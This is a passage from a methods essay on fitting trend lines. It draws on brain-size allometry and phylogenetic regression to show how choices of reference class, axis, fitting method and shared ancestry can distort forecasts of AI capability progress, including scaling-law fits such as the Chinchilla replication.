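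The share of human cortical neurons counted as prefrontal depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* uses the corpus callosum as the boundary and puts the share at 7.6%. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives figures that imply about 29%, but its boundary also includes areas involved in planning movement. Neither percentage can show that humans are unusual unless the same boundary is applied to other primates. Gabi and colleagues made such a comparison, but a boundary that leaves out more of the region in humans than in other primates could hide a real difference.

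The choice of reference region matters too. If the visual cortex grew unusually little in human evolution, every other region would look enlarged beside it. Smaers and colleagues therefore also compared the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex, as their opponents had done. In their own data, the human excess was borderline for grey matter (p = 0.061) and significant for white matter (p = 0.027). It was clearer in Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century measurements (p = 0.007), but their plot of those data shows only nine species, and the chimpanzee is the only great ape besides humans. Their own data set has more species, and they say that it underestimates the human expansion by design. On balance, these results favour a human excess, though less decisively than the comparisons with the visual cortex do.

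Analysts also have to choose between fitting one line and several. Smaers and colleagues found that parallel lines for humans, great apes and other primates fitted better than a single line. On each of their lines, the prefrontal cortex grows in direct proportion to the region they compare it with. But a steeper single line could pass near the same points, as the pooled line did in the invented example. Great apes have larger brains than any monkey, and humans larger than any great ape, so the groups hardly overlap in size, and it is hard to tell an effect of size from an effect of belonging to a group. The human group also has only one species, and a slope can't be estimated from one species.

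The disagreement may arise partly because researchers are making different claims. *Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex* concludes that the lobes have similar proportions in humans and great apes, but that association cortex, which combines information from other areas, takes up more of each lobe in humans. Someone could accept that and still deny that the frontal lobe as a whole is unusually large.

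Researchers could settle much of the rest by drawing the boundary from cell structure in many monkeys and every species of great ape, then measuring both volume and neuron number inside it. If humans still had more prefrontal cortex than the ape line predicts from the rest of their cortex, it would be hard to argue that its size is as expected. If the share of neurons inside that boundary were the same in all primates, Gabi and colleagues would be right about neuron numbers even if the volumes differed. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* finds that several frontal regions take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques, but three species are too few to tell whether this is peculiar to humans or ordinary scaling.

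### Which AI models to compare

Developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so the slope of a line fitted to all models depends partly on the mix of sizes. Suppose large models improve by 14 points a year, and small models improve at the same rate but score 15 points lower. If the share of small models grows from a quarter to three quarters over two years, the average score rises by 20.5 points instead of 28. A forecaster using that average would report progress of about 10 points a year, not 14. Fitting a separate level for each class removes this error if the forecaster knows which class each model belongs to. This isn't always obvious. For example, analysts can treat Anthropic's Mythos models either as part of the company's main series or as a separate class.

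Whether to use one company's models or the whole industry's depends on the question. A company that starts 12 points behind the leaders and catches up in two years improves by 20 points a year while the industry improves by 14. Its line is reasonable evidence of whether the company is advancing faster than its rivals, but poor evidence of whether AI progress has accelerated. The industry line, however, can obscure large differences between companies.

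Biologists have found such differences in trends over time. Shultz and Dunbar related brain size to body size and the date when each species' genus first appeared, using 511 living and fossil mammals. Relative brain size rose over time across the whole sample and among carnivores. Within the carnivores, it rose clearly in the group that includes dogs and bears, but the estimated rise in the group that includes cats was about a quarter as large and could have been zero. Venditti and colleagues, using a different method, also found a rising trend across mammals, but among individual orders they found one only in primates, carnivores and rodents. An industry trend could depend on two or three companies in the same way.

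Public models lag behind what developers can build. Suppose a company's ability rises by 14 points a year, and over one year it cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to two. Its public models then advance by sixteen months of progress in twelve. The public slope rises to about 19 points a year during the change and then returns to 14, but the line stays nearly five points higher than it would have been. A longer delay for safety testing would make public progress seem to slow down.

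Adding unreleased models doesn't necessarily solve this. If a company publishes internal scores only for its recent models, the late part of the line will include models that the early part would have left out. The forecaster needs results that are all internal or all public for the whole period, with matching dates.

### What selecting record-setters does

Forecasters often keep only frontier models, those that set a record when they were released. This removes small and outdated models without anyone having to classify them. It also means that forecasters are choosing which models belong on the line by the score itself.

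Suppose the scores of competing models are normally distributed around a trend, with a standard deviation of three points. The table shows what to expect of the best model in each quarter.

| Competing models per quarter | Average height of the best above the trend | Standard deviation of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 1.8 points |

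As long as the number of competitors stays the same, the best model stays the same average distance above the trend for all models, so a line fitted only to the best models is higher but has the same slope. The best models also scatter less around their line than all models do around theirs. A forecaster who used that smaller scatter to judge an ordinary release would call too many models outliers.

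The slope changes when the number of competitors changes. Going from four models a quarter to ten raises the expected best score by 1.5 points. If that happens over a year in which the underlying trend rises by 14 points, the best scores rise by 15.5, which looks like an 11% speed-up. The extra rise ends when the number of competitors stops growing.

Real record-setters also have to beat the models from every earlier quarter, so one model's lucky score can keep later models off the line. If the old trend still holds, a typical frontier model won't pass Claude Fable 5.2's score for about five months. Models released before then could all score where the old trend predicts without setting a record. A forecaster who keeps only record-setters would throw away the evidence that the high score was a fluke. An exceptional early model such as GPT-4 can similarly flatten the baseline for judging later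 progress.

More frequent releases can create another false speed-up, even without luck. If a developer improves steadily by 14 points a year and releases its best model every six months, its latest public model is on average three months, or 3.5 points, behind its best internal one. If the developer starts to release every two months, the average delay falls to one month, or 1.2 points. The best public score, averaged over time, gains an extra 2.3 points during the change, although the developer is improving no faster than before.

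An ordinary regression also gives more influence to years with more releases. If three models come out in one year and twelve in the next, the second year supplies four fifths of the data points. If those twelve happen to be unusually good or bad, the whole line moves towards them.

### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

Epoch AI tested for these effects by preparing the data for each of its four capability measures in four ways. Its usual version keeps only models that set a record. A named-release version keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, whether or not they set a record.

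The other two versions give a score for every day. Epoch AI's "daily max" carries the latest record forward until a better model arrives, while "daily interpolated" draws a straight line from each record to the next. If one record-setter scores 140 on January 1 and the next scores 146 on July 1, the daily maximum on April 1 is still 140, but the interpolated score is about 143. Interpolation removes the false speed-up that comes from updating the record more often, and a daily series keeps busy years from counting more than quiet ones.

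Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, including the acceleration in three of the four measures. This is good evidence that the acceleration doesn't come simply from more frequent releases. The four versions aren't independent tests, though, because three of them start from the same record-setters. Only the version with named releases also includes models that didn't set a record, but companies may know how well a model performs before they decide whether to give it the next number. Any fault in the underlying capability score would also affect all four versions.

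The daily versions can turn a few dozen record-setters into more than a thousand values, but those values contain no more information than the models behind them. When Epoch AI compared possible curves, it therefore left out whole blocks of days instead of single days. Interpolation can fill a gap only after the next record is set, so nobody could have calculated the figure of 143 in April. Interpolation is useful for studying past trends but not for judging the latest model on the day of its release.

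### Fixing the reference class in advance

Martin and Isler point out that biologists have no widely accepted, objective way to detect separate groups. Someone usually finds them by deciding to analyse part of the data separately. AI forecasters have the same freedom. Four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include small models or unreleased ones, give 16 possible reference classes. If there were no break and each class had an independent 5% chance of falsely showing one, the chance that at least one class would show a break would be 56%. Real classes share many models, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

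A forecaster should therefore write down the question and the reference class before seeing the new result, and define the class by facts other than the score. If the question is whether public AI progress has sped up, the class might be every main numbered release from three named companies since March 2023, each at its highest publicly available setting. The forecaster should also say how to treat previews, small variants and models with no published score. After the result comes in, repeating the test on a few other classes, also chosen in advance, shows how much the answer depends on the choice of class. If adding or removing one company reverses the answer, the forecaster should report that instead of choosing one answer.

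Fixing the groups too rigidly can hide a real change. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution*, a study of fish, found shifts in the relationship between brain and body size, but an analysis that assumed a single relationship for each order could not detect two of them. Forecasters should therefore be free to look for groups they did not expect. But if someone defines a new class because a recent model scored unusually high, that model can't also count as evidence that the class is different. The evidence has to come from models released later, which the forecaster assigns to the class before seeing their scores.

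## Choosing the horizontal axis and allowing for error in it

A forecaster needs a horizontal position for each model, such as its release date or its training compute. Developers announce release dates to the day, but outsiders often have to estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biologists have a similar problem with body mass, because they estimate a species' average from a sample of individuals. Random error in the horizontal position makes the fitted line too flat, whereas random error in the score adds scatter without changing the slope on average.

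### Why error in x flattens the line

If the errors in x are independent of the true values, the least-squares slope is on average

fitted slope = true slope × var(true x) / (var(true x) + var(error))

Statisticians call this regression dilution. Models with the highest recorded compute are more likely than others to have had their compute overestimated. Their scores reflect their true, lower compute, which pulls the right-hand end of the line down. Underestimates pull the left-hand end up in the same way.

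Suppose the base-10 logarithm of training compute has a standard deviation of 1 across a set of models. A typical error of 0.3 on this scale, or a factor of two, reduces the fitted slope to 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92%, of the true slope. An error of 0.6, or a factor of four, reduces it to 1/(1 + 0.36), or 74%. If developers disclosed less about their recent models, the typical error might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. A forecaster who fitted the two periods separately would then find a slope 20% lower in the second, even if the same increase in compute still raised capability by as much as before.

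The same error flattens the fitted slope more when the models are closer together on the horizontal axis. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, an error of 0.3 reduces the slope to 74% of its true value. This can also create a false level shift. Suppose the true line rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new group of models uses 100 times as much compute on average as an old group. The group averages are 20 points apart, as they should be. But if each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an error of 0.3, the fitted slope within each is only 7.35. Halfway between the groups, the old line is 7.35 points above the old average and the new line is 7.35 points below the new one. The two lines are therefore 5.3 points apart there, when they should be the same line.

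Errors that all go in one direction have a different effect. If outsiders estimate the compute of every recent model at half its true value, those models will appear three points above the line in this example, no matter how many there are.

Warton, Wright and colleagues (2006), in *Bivariate line-fitting methods for allometry*, describe a correction for random error:

corrected slope = fitted slope × var(observed x) / (var(observed x) − var(error))

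With an error of 0.6 in the first example, the observed variance is 1.36 and the error variance 0.36, so the forecaster multiplies the fitted slope by 1.36 / (1.36 − 0.36), which is 1.36. The forecaster has to estimate the error variance from repeated measurements, such as several independent estimates of the same model's compute. If the estimates all rely on the same wrong assumption, they will agree too closely and the correction will be too small. Warton and colleagues also warn that the corrected slope can be erratic when the error is large compared with the spread of the data.

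### Least squares or reduced major axis

Ordinary least squares minimises the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Many biologists have preferred reduced major axis (RMA) regression, partly because it doesn't assign all the scatter to the vertical variable. Its slope is the standard deviation of y divided by the standard deviation of x, given the same sign as the correlation. *Only Half Right*, a study of male and female body size, notes that the least-squares slope equals the RMA slope multiplied by the correlation r. Across the study's 1,520 bird species, r was 0.996, so the two slopes differed by less than half a percent. At a correlation of 0.8, the RMA slope is 25% steeper than the least-squares slope.

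Error in x lowers the correlation, but so does anything else that scatters the points. Warton and colleagues distinguish measurement error from "equation error", the real departures of species from the line. Humans, for example, are far above the mammalian line, and more accurate measurements wouldn't move them onto it. Reduced major axis (RMA) regression treats part of this real variation as error in x. It gives the right slope only when the error in x and the scatter in y are equally large relative to the true spread of each variable.

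In the table, the true slope is 1 and the true values of x and y each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Error in x | Scatter in y | Least-squares slope | RMA slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

RMA can therefore create a false acceleration in a trend over time. Suppose scores rise by 14 points a year and the release dates have a standard deviation of six months. If the scatter around the line is 3 points, the RMA slope is 15.2. If the scatter grows to 6 points, the RMA slope rises to 18.4, although scores still rise by 14 points a year. The least-squares slope averages 14 in both cases.

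Biologists still disagree about when to use RMA. Warton and colleagues say that error in x is not a sufficient reason to use it, but they recommend RMA or a close relative for estimating a scaling exponent, for example to test whether brain mass scales with body mass to the power 2/3 or 3/4. Richard Smith argued in 2009 that the choice should depend on whether the relationship is symmetric. RMA is suitable if a researcher wants one line that stays the same when the axes are swapped, but least squares is better when one variable explains or predicts the other, with a correction for error in x if necessary. In *Interpreting the Evolutionary Regression* (2012), Hansen and Bartoszek argue that biologists should never use RMA to estimate allometric slopes, because it is strongly biased whenever there is real biological variation around the line.

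Simulations give some support to both RMA and least squares. *The structural relationship* concludes that RMA is preferable if the error in x is more than a third of the error in y, and least squares is acceptable otherwise. *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants* cites simulations in which least squares was more accurate when y varied much more than x for reasons unrelated to the line. Some researchers fit both lines, as in *Expanded tibiae enhance male mating success in the damselfly Platycnemis phyllopoda*.

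Least squares is the better choice for AI trends over time, because the dates are nearly free of error and the forecaster wants to predict scores from them. Even a random error of one month in each date would lower the slope by only about 1% over three years of evenly spaced releases. For trends against compute, the choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An outsider who predicts a new model's score from a rough compute estimate should use the uncorrected line, provided the estimate is about as rough as the earlier ones. A developer who knows the exact compute of its next model needs the corrected slope, and so does anyone comparing two periods with different amounts of error. RMA is more suitable for converting between two capability indices, since neither explains the other, but only if their relative errors are similar.

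### Release date or training compute

A trend against time can accelerate simply because developers spend more. A simple model of the score is

score = constant + k·log10(compute) + g·years

Here k is the gain from ten times as much compute, and g is the yearly gain from better methods at a fixed amount of compute. If log compute rises by s a year, the slope over time is k·s + g. The slope against log compute alone is k + g/s, because methods also improve while compute grows.

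*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, which makes s about 0.61. The table shows what would happen if that factor rose to ten, with k set at 10 points and g at 5 for illustration.

| Slope of the trend | Compute grows 4.1 times a year | Compute grows 10 times a year |
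|---|---|---|
| Points per year | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| Points per tenfold compute | 18.2 | 15.0 |

The same change in spending looks like a 35% speed-up on one axis and a 17% slowdown on the other, though neither k nor g has changed. The faster yearly progress is real, and someone who only wants to know when models will reach a certain score should count it. But it lasts only as long as developers can keep increasing compute tenfold each year, so it is not evidence that research has sped up.

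Fitting compute and date together can separate their effects, but only if models released at about the same time differ in compute. Regression dilution is also worse here, because only the spread in compute among models of the same date helps estimate k. If that spread is 0.5 and the error is 0.3, the estimate of k falls from 10 to 7.4. Later models tend to use more compute, so the regression attributes most of the missing gain to date, and the estimate of g rises from 5 to 6.6. Poor compute estimates would then make algorithmic progress look about a third faster than it is.

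*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this way of measuring algorithmic progress to how economists measure productivity, which is as the growth that measured inputs don't explain. Any mistake about the inputs therefore ends up in the estimate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that allowing for the link between compute and measured efficiency may reduce a leading estimate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten.

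Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but with much higher running costs. On a plot against pre-training compute, that gain would look like a level shift equal to k, though some of it would come from computation not included in pre-training compute.

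### Offsets and exponents in scaling laws

AI researchers also fit lines to models they train themselves, for which they know the compute and data exactly. A scaling law relates a model's error to the size of its training set, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or its compute. In its simplest form, it is the allometric equation with a negative exponent. Researchers often call the coefficient, which sets the level of the line, the offset.

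Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on larger and larger datasets in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better designs and training methods lowered the error but hardly changed the exponent relating error to dataset size. Two different kinds of word-prediction network both had an exponent of about −0.066, so doubling the data reduced the error by 4.4% in each. For models that predict text one character at a time, changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the whole curve by about 5% and left the exponent near −0.095. At that slope, a 5% reduction has the same effect as using about 1.7 times as much data, whether the dataset is small or large. These are level shifts when error is plotted against training-set size, and they don't establish that slopes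 against compute are also fixed.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, built a similar pattern into a method for predicting benchmark scores. They assumed that a few underlying skills determine a model's scores, and that each skill depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. All model families share the same slopes, but each has its own level, which represents how efficiently it turns resources into skill. The method can therefore predict a large model's scores using only one small model from its family. On 12 benchmarks and 30 families, its errors were often lower than those of rival methods.

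That is good evidence that a shared slope is useful for prediction, but weaker evidence that families really have the same slope. In the main experiment, the researchers used only one model from the family they were predicting, and no method can estimate a slope from one model. When they used two models per family and let a rival method fit separate slopes, the results were similar. But a slope estimated from two models is so noisy that a shared one can predict better even if the families' true slopes differ.

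A change of slope means an invention helps more at larger scales. Suppose error falls as compute^−0.08 with an old method and compute^−0.10 with a new one. To match the new method's error, the old method needs more compute by a factor that grows as the new method's compute^0.25, so the factor becomes ten times larger when the new method's compute increases 10,000-fold. If the exponents were equal, the factor would stay the same.

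Gundlach and colleagues tested for such differences by training small language models. Most changes introduced since 2017 gave about the same advantage at every scale, consistent with earlier results from Hestness and colleagues. The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, to Transformers, the design behind most current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the measured curves to 2023 compute budgets gives early Transformers a 352-fold advantage over LSTMs.

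The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) allowed for changing exponents in its fits to published results and found the effect negligible. The models it used were of realistic size but differed in many ways besides the one of interest. Gundlach and colleagues controlled those differences, but none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better at larger sizes. Their experiments are good evidence that the gap grows with scale, but the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation.

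If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word. As the series' compute grows, its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so its yearly progress against that baseline is zero. Faster growth in spending on compute could therefore raise the measured rate of algorithmic progress without any new invention.

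Ho and colleagues recognise the same issue in their capability index. Their main estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that better methods move the line relating capability to log compute up or down, but they also consider a version in which the line gets steeper. In that version, with each developer's compute held fixed, better methods could raise capability much more for a developer with a large compute budget than for one with a small budget.

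### The Chinchilla replication

Researchers can also get the wrong slope from good data if the fitting procedure fails. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that both should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. One of their three methods fitted the formula

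loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The best model size then grows as compute^a, with a = β/(α + β).

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

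| Quantity | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for best model size, a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of 80% confidence interval for a | 0.001 | About 0.05 |
| Recommended tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

If compute grows a thousandfold, the model would grow 23-fold using the original fit's value of a and 35-fold using the new one. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with their other two methods, so the mistake didn't undermine their main conclusion.

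Most of the trouble came from an optimiser that stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made further improvements look too small to pursue. To estimate their uncertainty, they refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data. Those fits also stopped close to where they started, so nearly all of them gave the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a genuine interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause.

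Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula less accurate. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, it raises the predicted contribution of limited data by about 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues could see the effect in the residuals, which were not centred on zero.

Least squares has an exact solution for a straight line, so the fit can't go wrong by stopping too early. Forecasters who use a numerical optimiser, for example to estimate an index from many benchmarks, should run it from several starting values and check that it reaches the same answer each time. They can't rely on a narrow confidence interval instead, because the same failure that gives a wrong answer can also make the interval narrower.

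The scaling law that Chinchilla replaced had a problem with its horizontal axis. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting more of any extra compute into model size, and less into data, than Chinchilla later did. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the difference partly to Kaplan's use of small models and partly to his leaving out embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. These make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, so omitting them moves small models further to the left than large ones. This error changes the slope even when researchers know every model's exact size.

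*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered data from another figure in the Chinchilla paper and estimated the exponent *a* at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) obtained 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for data from 323 training runs. The difference between 0.50 and 0.52 is too small, given that interval, to suggest that the two sets of models scale differently.

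*Neural Scaling Universality* grouped training runs with similar compute and looked for the model size with the lowest loss in each group. A popular version of this method fits a parabola to each group. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in this version, and traces errors in extrapolation to the choice of model sizes. The true curve is symmetric, like a parabola, only if α and β are equal. Otherwise, the lowest point of the parabola can be in the wrong place even without noise, and more training runs of the same sizes won't correct the error.

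## Allowing for shared ancestry among data points

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a slope assumes that each data point departs from the line independently of the others. Related species often break this assumption, and AI models that share data, code or weights can too.

### Why twenty species are not twenty observations

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagined a biologist who regresses brain size on body size in eight species. If the species were eight independent points, estimating the level and the slope would leave six degrees of freedom. But if they are four pairs of close relatives, there are very nearly four independent points, leaving only two degrees of freedom.

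Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that evolved at random and independently of each other. The groups diverged early, so their points formed two clusters, and a line through two clusters nearly always has a slope. The slope was significant in an ordinary regression (p < 0.05), although neither group showed a relationship on its own. He reckoned that the plot had closer to 3 independent points than 40. A rank-based test did little better, and picking species at random doesn't help, because the sample still comes from the same two clusters.

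His solution was to analyse differences between relatives, which biologists call independent contrasts. Two sister species share all their history up to the point where they split, so the difference between them reflects only what happened afterwards. The biologist then estimates the brain and body size of the pair's common ancestor, compares that ancestor with its own nearest relative, and repeats this down the tree. Eight species give seven independent differences in brain size to compare with seven in body size.

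### Generalized least squares

Biologists now usually do this calculation in matrix form, as phylogenetic regression:

b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

Here y lists the brain masses, X has a column of ones and a column of body masses, and b contains the intercept and the slope. V describes how strongly the species' departures from the line vary together. If V has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, the formula gives the ordinary least-squares line.

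Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, explains how to read V from a tree. The standard model is Brownian motion, in which a trait changes at random and its variance grows in proportion to time. Two species share the same changes until they split, then change independently. Their entry in V is therefore the length of the path from the root to their split, and each species' diagonal entry is the distance from the root to that species.

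Suppose a tree has a total length of 1, and species A and B split after 0.8, as do C and D. The two pairs share no ancestry after the root.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The effective sample size is the number of independent species that would estimate the average as well as the related species do. It is the sum of the entries in V⁻¹ when the tree has length 1. Each pair contributes 2/(1 + 0.8), or 1.1, so the four species count as 2.2 independent ones. With ten species in each group instead of two, all splitting at 0.8, the twenty species count as only 2.4, and adding more species to those groups could never raise the figure above 2.5.

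Ané shows that such a ceiling exists whenever a few long branches leave the root. In one real data set, 25 plant species gave about as much information about their common ancestor's flower size as 5.5 independent species would. In another, 49 mammals were equivalent to about 6.1 independent ones.

These figures apply to the average. A slope can be estimated much more precisely. If body size also evolves along the tree, every pair of sister species adds new evidence about how brain and body change together, even when the ancestor's brain size remains uncertain. Ané found that the slope's variance then keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of species. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, therefore proposed another measure, based on how much of each species' value can't be predicted from the other species. By that measure, the twenty species in the example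 have an effective sample size of about 5.2.

The four-species tree also shows how the correction can change a slope. If the species have log body masses of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and log brain masses of 1.0, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.1, the slope is 0.5 within each pair and 0.8 between the pair averages. Ordinary least squares gives 0.74, because most of the spread in body mass is between the pairs. Phylogenetic regression gives 0.59, because it puts more weight on the differences within pairs, where close relatives have had little time to drift apart at random.

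### Pagel's λ and the residuals

The full correction is too strong if close relatives resemble each other less than Brownian motion predicts. Mark Pagel introduced a number, λ, that multiplies the off-diagonal entries of V. The tree has no effect at λ = 0, and the correction applies in full at λ = 1. Biologists usually estimate λ from the data along with the slope. The table shows the effect of λ on the four species.

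| λ | Correlation within a pair | Effective sample size for the average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.59 |

Phylogenetic regression makes an assumption about the residuals, not about the traits themselves. In 2010 Liam Revell pointed out that researchers often made the mistake of testing the traits, and used phylogenetic regression if brain size or body size followed the tree. Suppose body mass follows the tree closely, and brain mass depends only on body mass plus independent noise. Close relatives will then have similar traits but not similar residuals, so ordinary least squares is the right method. Revell recommended estimating λ for the residuals while fitting the line.

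The same distinction applies to AI trends. Two successive models from one company usually have similar scores, partly because they came out at about the same time, which the trend line already accounts for. The forecaster needs to know whether models from the same company tend to fall on the same side of the line.

λ is hard to estimate from only a few data points. Brownian motion can also be the wrong model. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* describes it as the most widely used approach to testing hypotheses about brain size, but unsuitable for studying how species adapt to external factors. A common alternative adds a pull towards an optimum, so the influence of a distant ancestor fades.

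### When a group is a single branch

Shared ancestry causes the most trouble when all the members of a group descend from one branch of the tree. Suppose A and B are fruit-eaters, C and D are leaf-eaters, all four have the same body mass, and a biologist wants to know whether the fruit-eaters lie on a higher line. If species depart from the line with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.34. If each pair instead had one fruit-eater and one leaf-eater, the biologist could compare close relatives, and the standard error would be 0.45.

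Adding species to the two groups hardly helps. The standard error would still be about 1.26 with hundreds of fruit-eaters descended from the ancestor of A and B and hundreds of leaf-eaters descended from the ancestor of C and D. This is because Brownian motion predicts some change on every branch, and the data contain only one change from one group to the other. In Ané's plant data, three parasitic species with gigantic flowers share a single branch. The effective sample size for estimating a shift on that branch was only 2.7, so biologists could expect to detect only a large shift.

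Adams and Collyer (2018) found in *Phylogenetic ANOVA* that tests for differences between groups lost statistical power when the groups were tightly clumped on the tree. The same problem can affect phylogenetic ANCOVA, the test for separate levels and slopes that *Testing species' deviation from allometric predictions using the phylogenetic regression* (2016) describes. A non-significant result for a clumped group is therefore weak evidence that its level is the same as that of other groups.

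Reasoning models are a similar case, because they all date from September 2024 or later. A forecaster who compares them with earlier models can't easily separate the effect of reasoning training from other changes around that time. It is cleaner to compare models trained from the same base, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning model V3. Such pairs can show how much reasoning training raises a score, but not whether later progress is faster.

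### Martin's objection to contrasts

The studies Felsenstein criticised included Robert Martin's 1981 regression of brain weight on body weight in mammals. Martin later argued that contrasts between closely related species can do more harm than good. Ordinary regression across mammals gives a slope of about 0.75, but Paul Harvey and Pagel had obtained 0.69 from contrasts. Martin tested the difference by repeatedly picking one species at random from each order of placental mammals. Both methods then gave an average slope of 0.75. When he picked two species per order, ordinary regression still gave about 0.74, but contrasts gave 0.69.

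He argues that close relatives differ so little in body mass that measurement errors and real differences in level can overwhelm that difference. Level shifts further up the tree cause another problem. The method estimates ancestors by averaging species, which spreads one shift over several contrasts.

Errors in body mass would indeed lower the slope, through regression dilution. If sister species typically differ by 0.3 natural-log units, or about 35%, an error of 0.1 in each body mass would reduce the slope to 82% of its true value. But differences in level would only add scatter unless they were correlated with differences in body mass. The slope may also be genuinely shallower among close relatives, as Baker and colleagues found when they compared individuals with species. Martin's experiment shows that adding close relatives changes the estimated slope, but it doesn't establish that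 0.75 is correct.

Martin also doubted that shared ancestry was as serious a problem as Felsenstein thought. Close relatives have similar brain masses partly because they have similar body masses. When he removed the effect of body mass, about 35% of the remaining variation in brain mass was between species in the same genus or genera in the same family. For gestation period the figure was only 7%. The need for a correction therefore differs from trait to trait, which is a good reason to estimate λ instead of assuming it is 0 or 1.

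### The brain-lag data

Correcting for ancestry does not remove every difference in level. For example, researchers debate whether brain size lags behind body size in evolution. If it does, a species that has recently grown larger than its sister species should have a small brain for its new size, and the shortfall should shrink with time. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that brains have changed more slowly than bodies in some pairs where one species rapidly changed size, such as pairs with a dwarf form.

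In *How quickly do brains catch up with bodies?*, Deaner and Nunn (1999) tested the idea in pairs of related primates. They calculated how far each pair's difference in brain mass departed from the value expected for its difference in body mass. They compared these residuals with the time since the two species had split and found no correlation. The result was the same when they used males instead of females or other estimates of body mass, and when they allowed for social and ecological differences.

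Robin Dunbar later reanalysed the data and argued that differences in level between groups had hidden a lag. For example, suppose three pairs in one group split 1, 2 and 3 million years ago and have brain residuals of −1%, 2% and 5%. Three pairs in another group split 3, 4 and 5 million years ago and have residuals of −5%, −2% and 1%. In each group the residual rises by three percentage points per million years, but a single line fitted to all six pairs is flat.

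Comparing sister species removes the history they share, but the pairs can still belong to groups with different levels, so an analyst has to check for both shared ancestry and differences in level. Dunbar's conclusion also depends on having a reason for the grouping other than the plot.

### How AI models are related

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data, so the two models share most of what they learned. Models can also be related through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), common training text, or staff who move between companies. Faults in a benchmark can push the scores of many models in the same direction.

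Researchers can draw family trees for openly published models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. One family, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. The paper found that models in the same family had more similar metadata, such as licences, languages and tasks, than randomly chosen models did.

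However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. Under Brownian motion, siblings should be less alike, because two branches separate them and only one separates a parent from its child. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to fast changes in the metadata that tend to go in the same direction. If capability changes in a similar way, a trend line over time would account for some of the shared change, but we can't tell from metadata whether capability does change that way.

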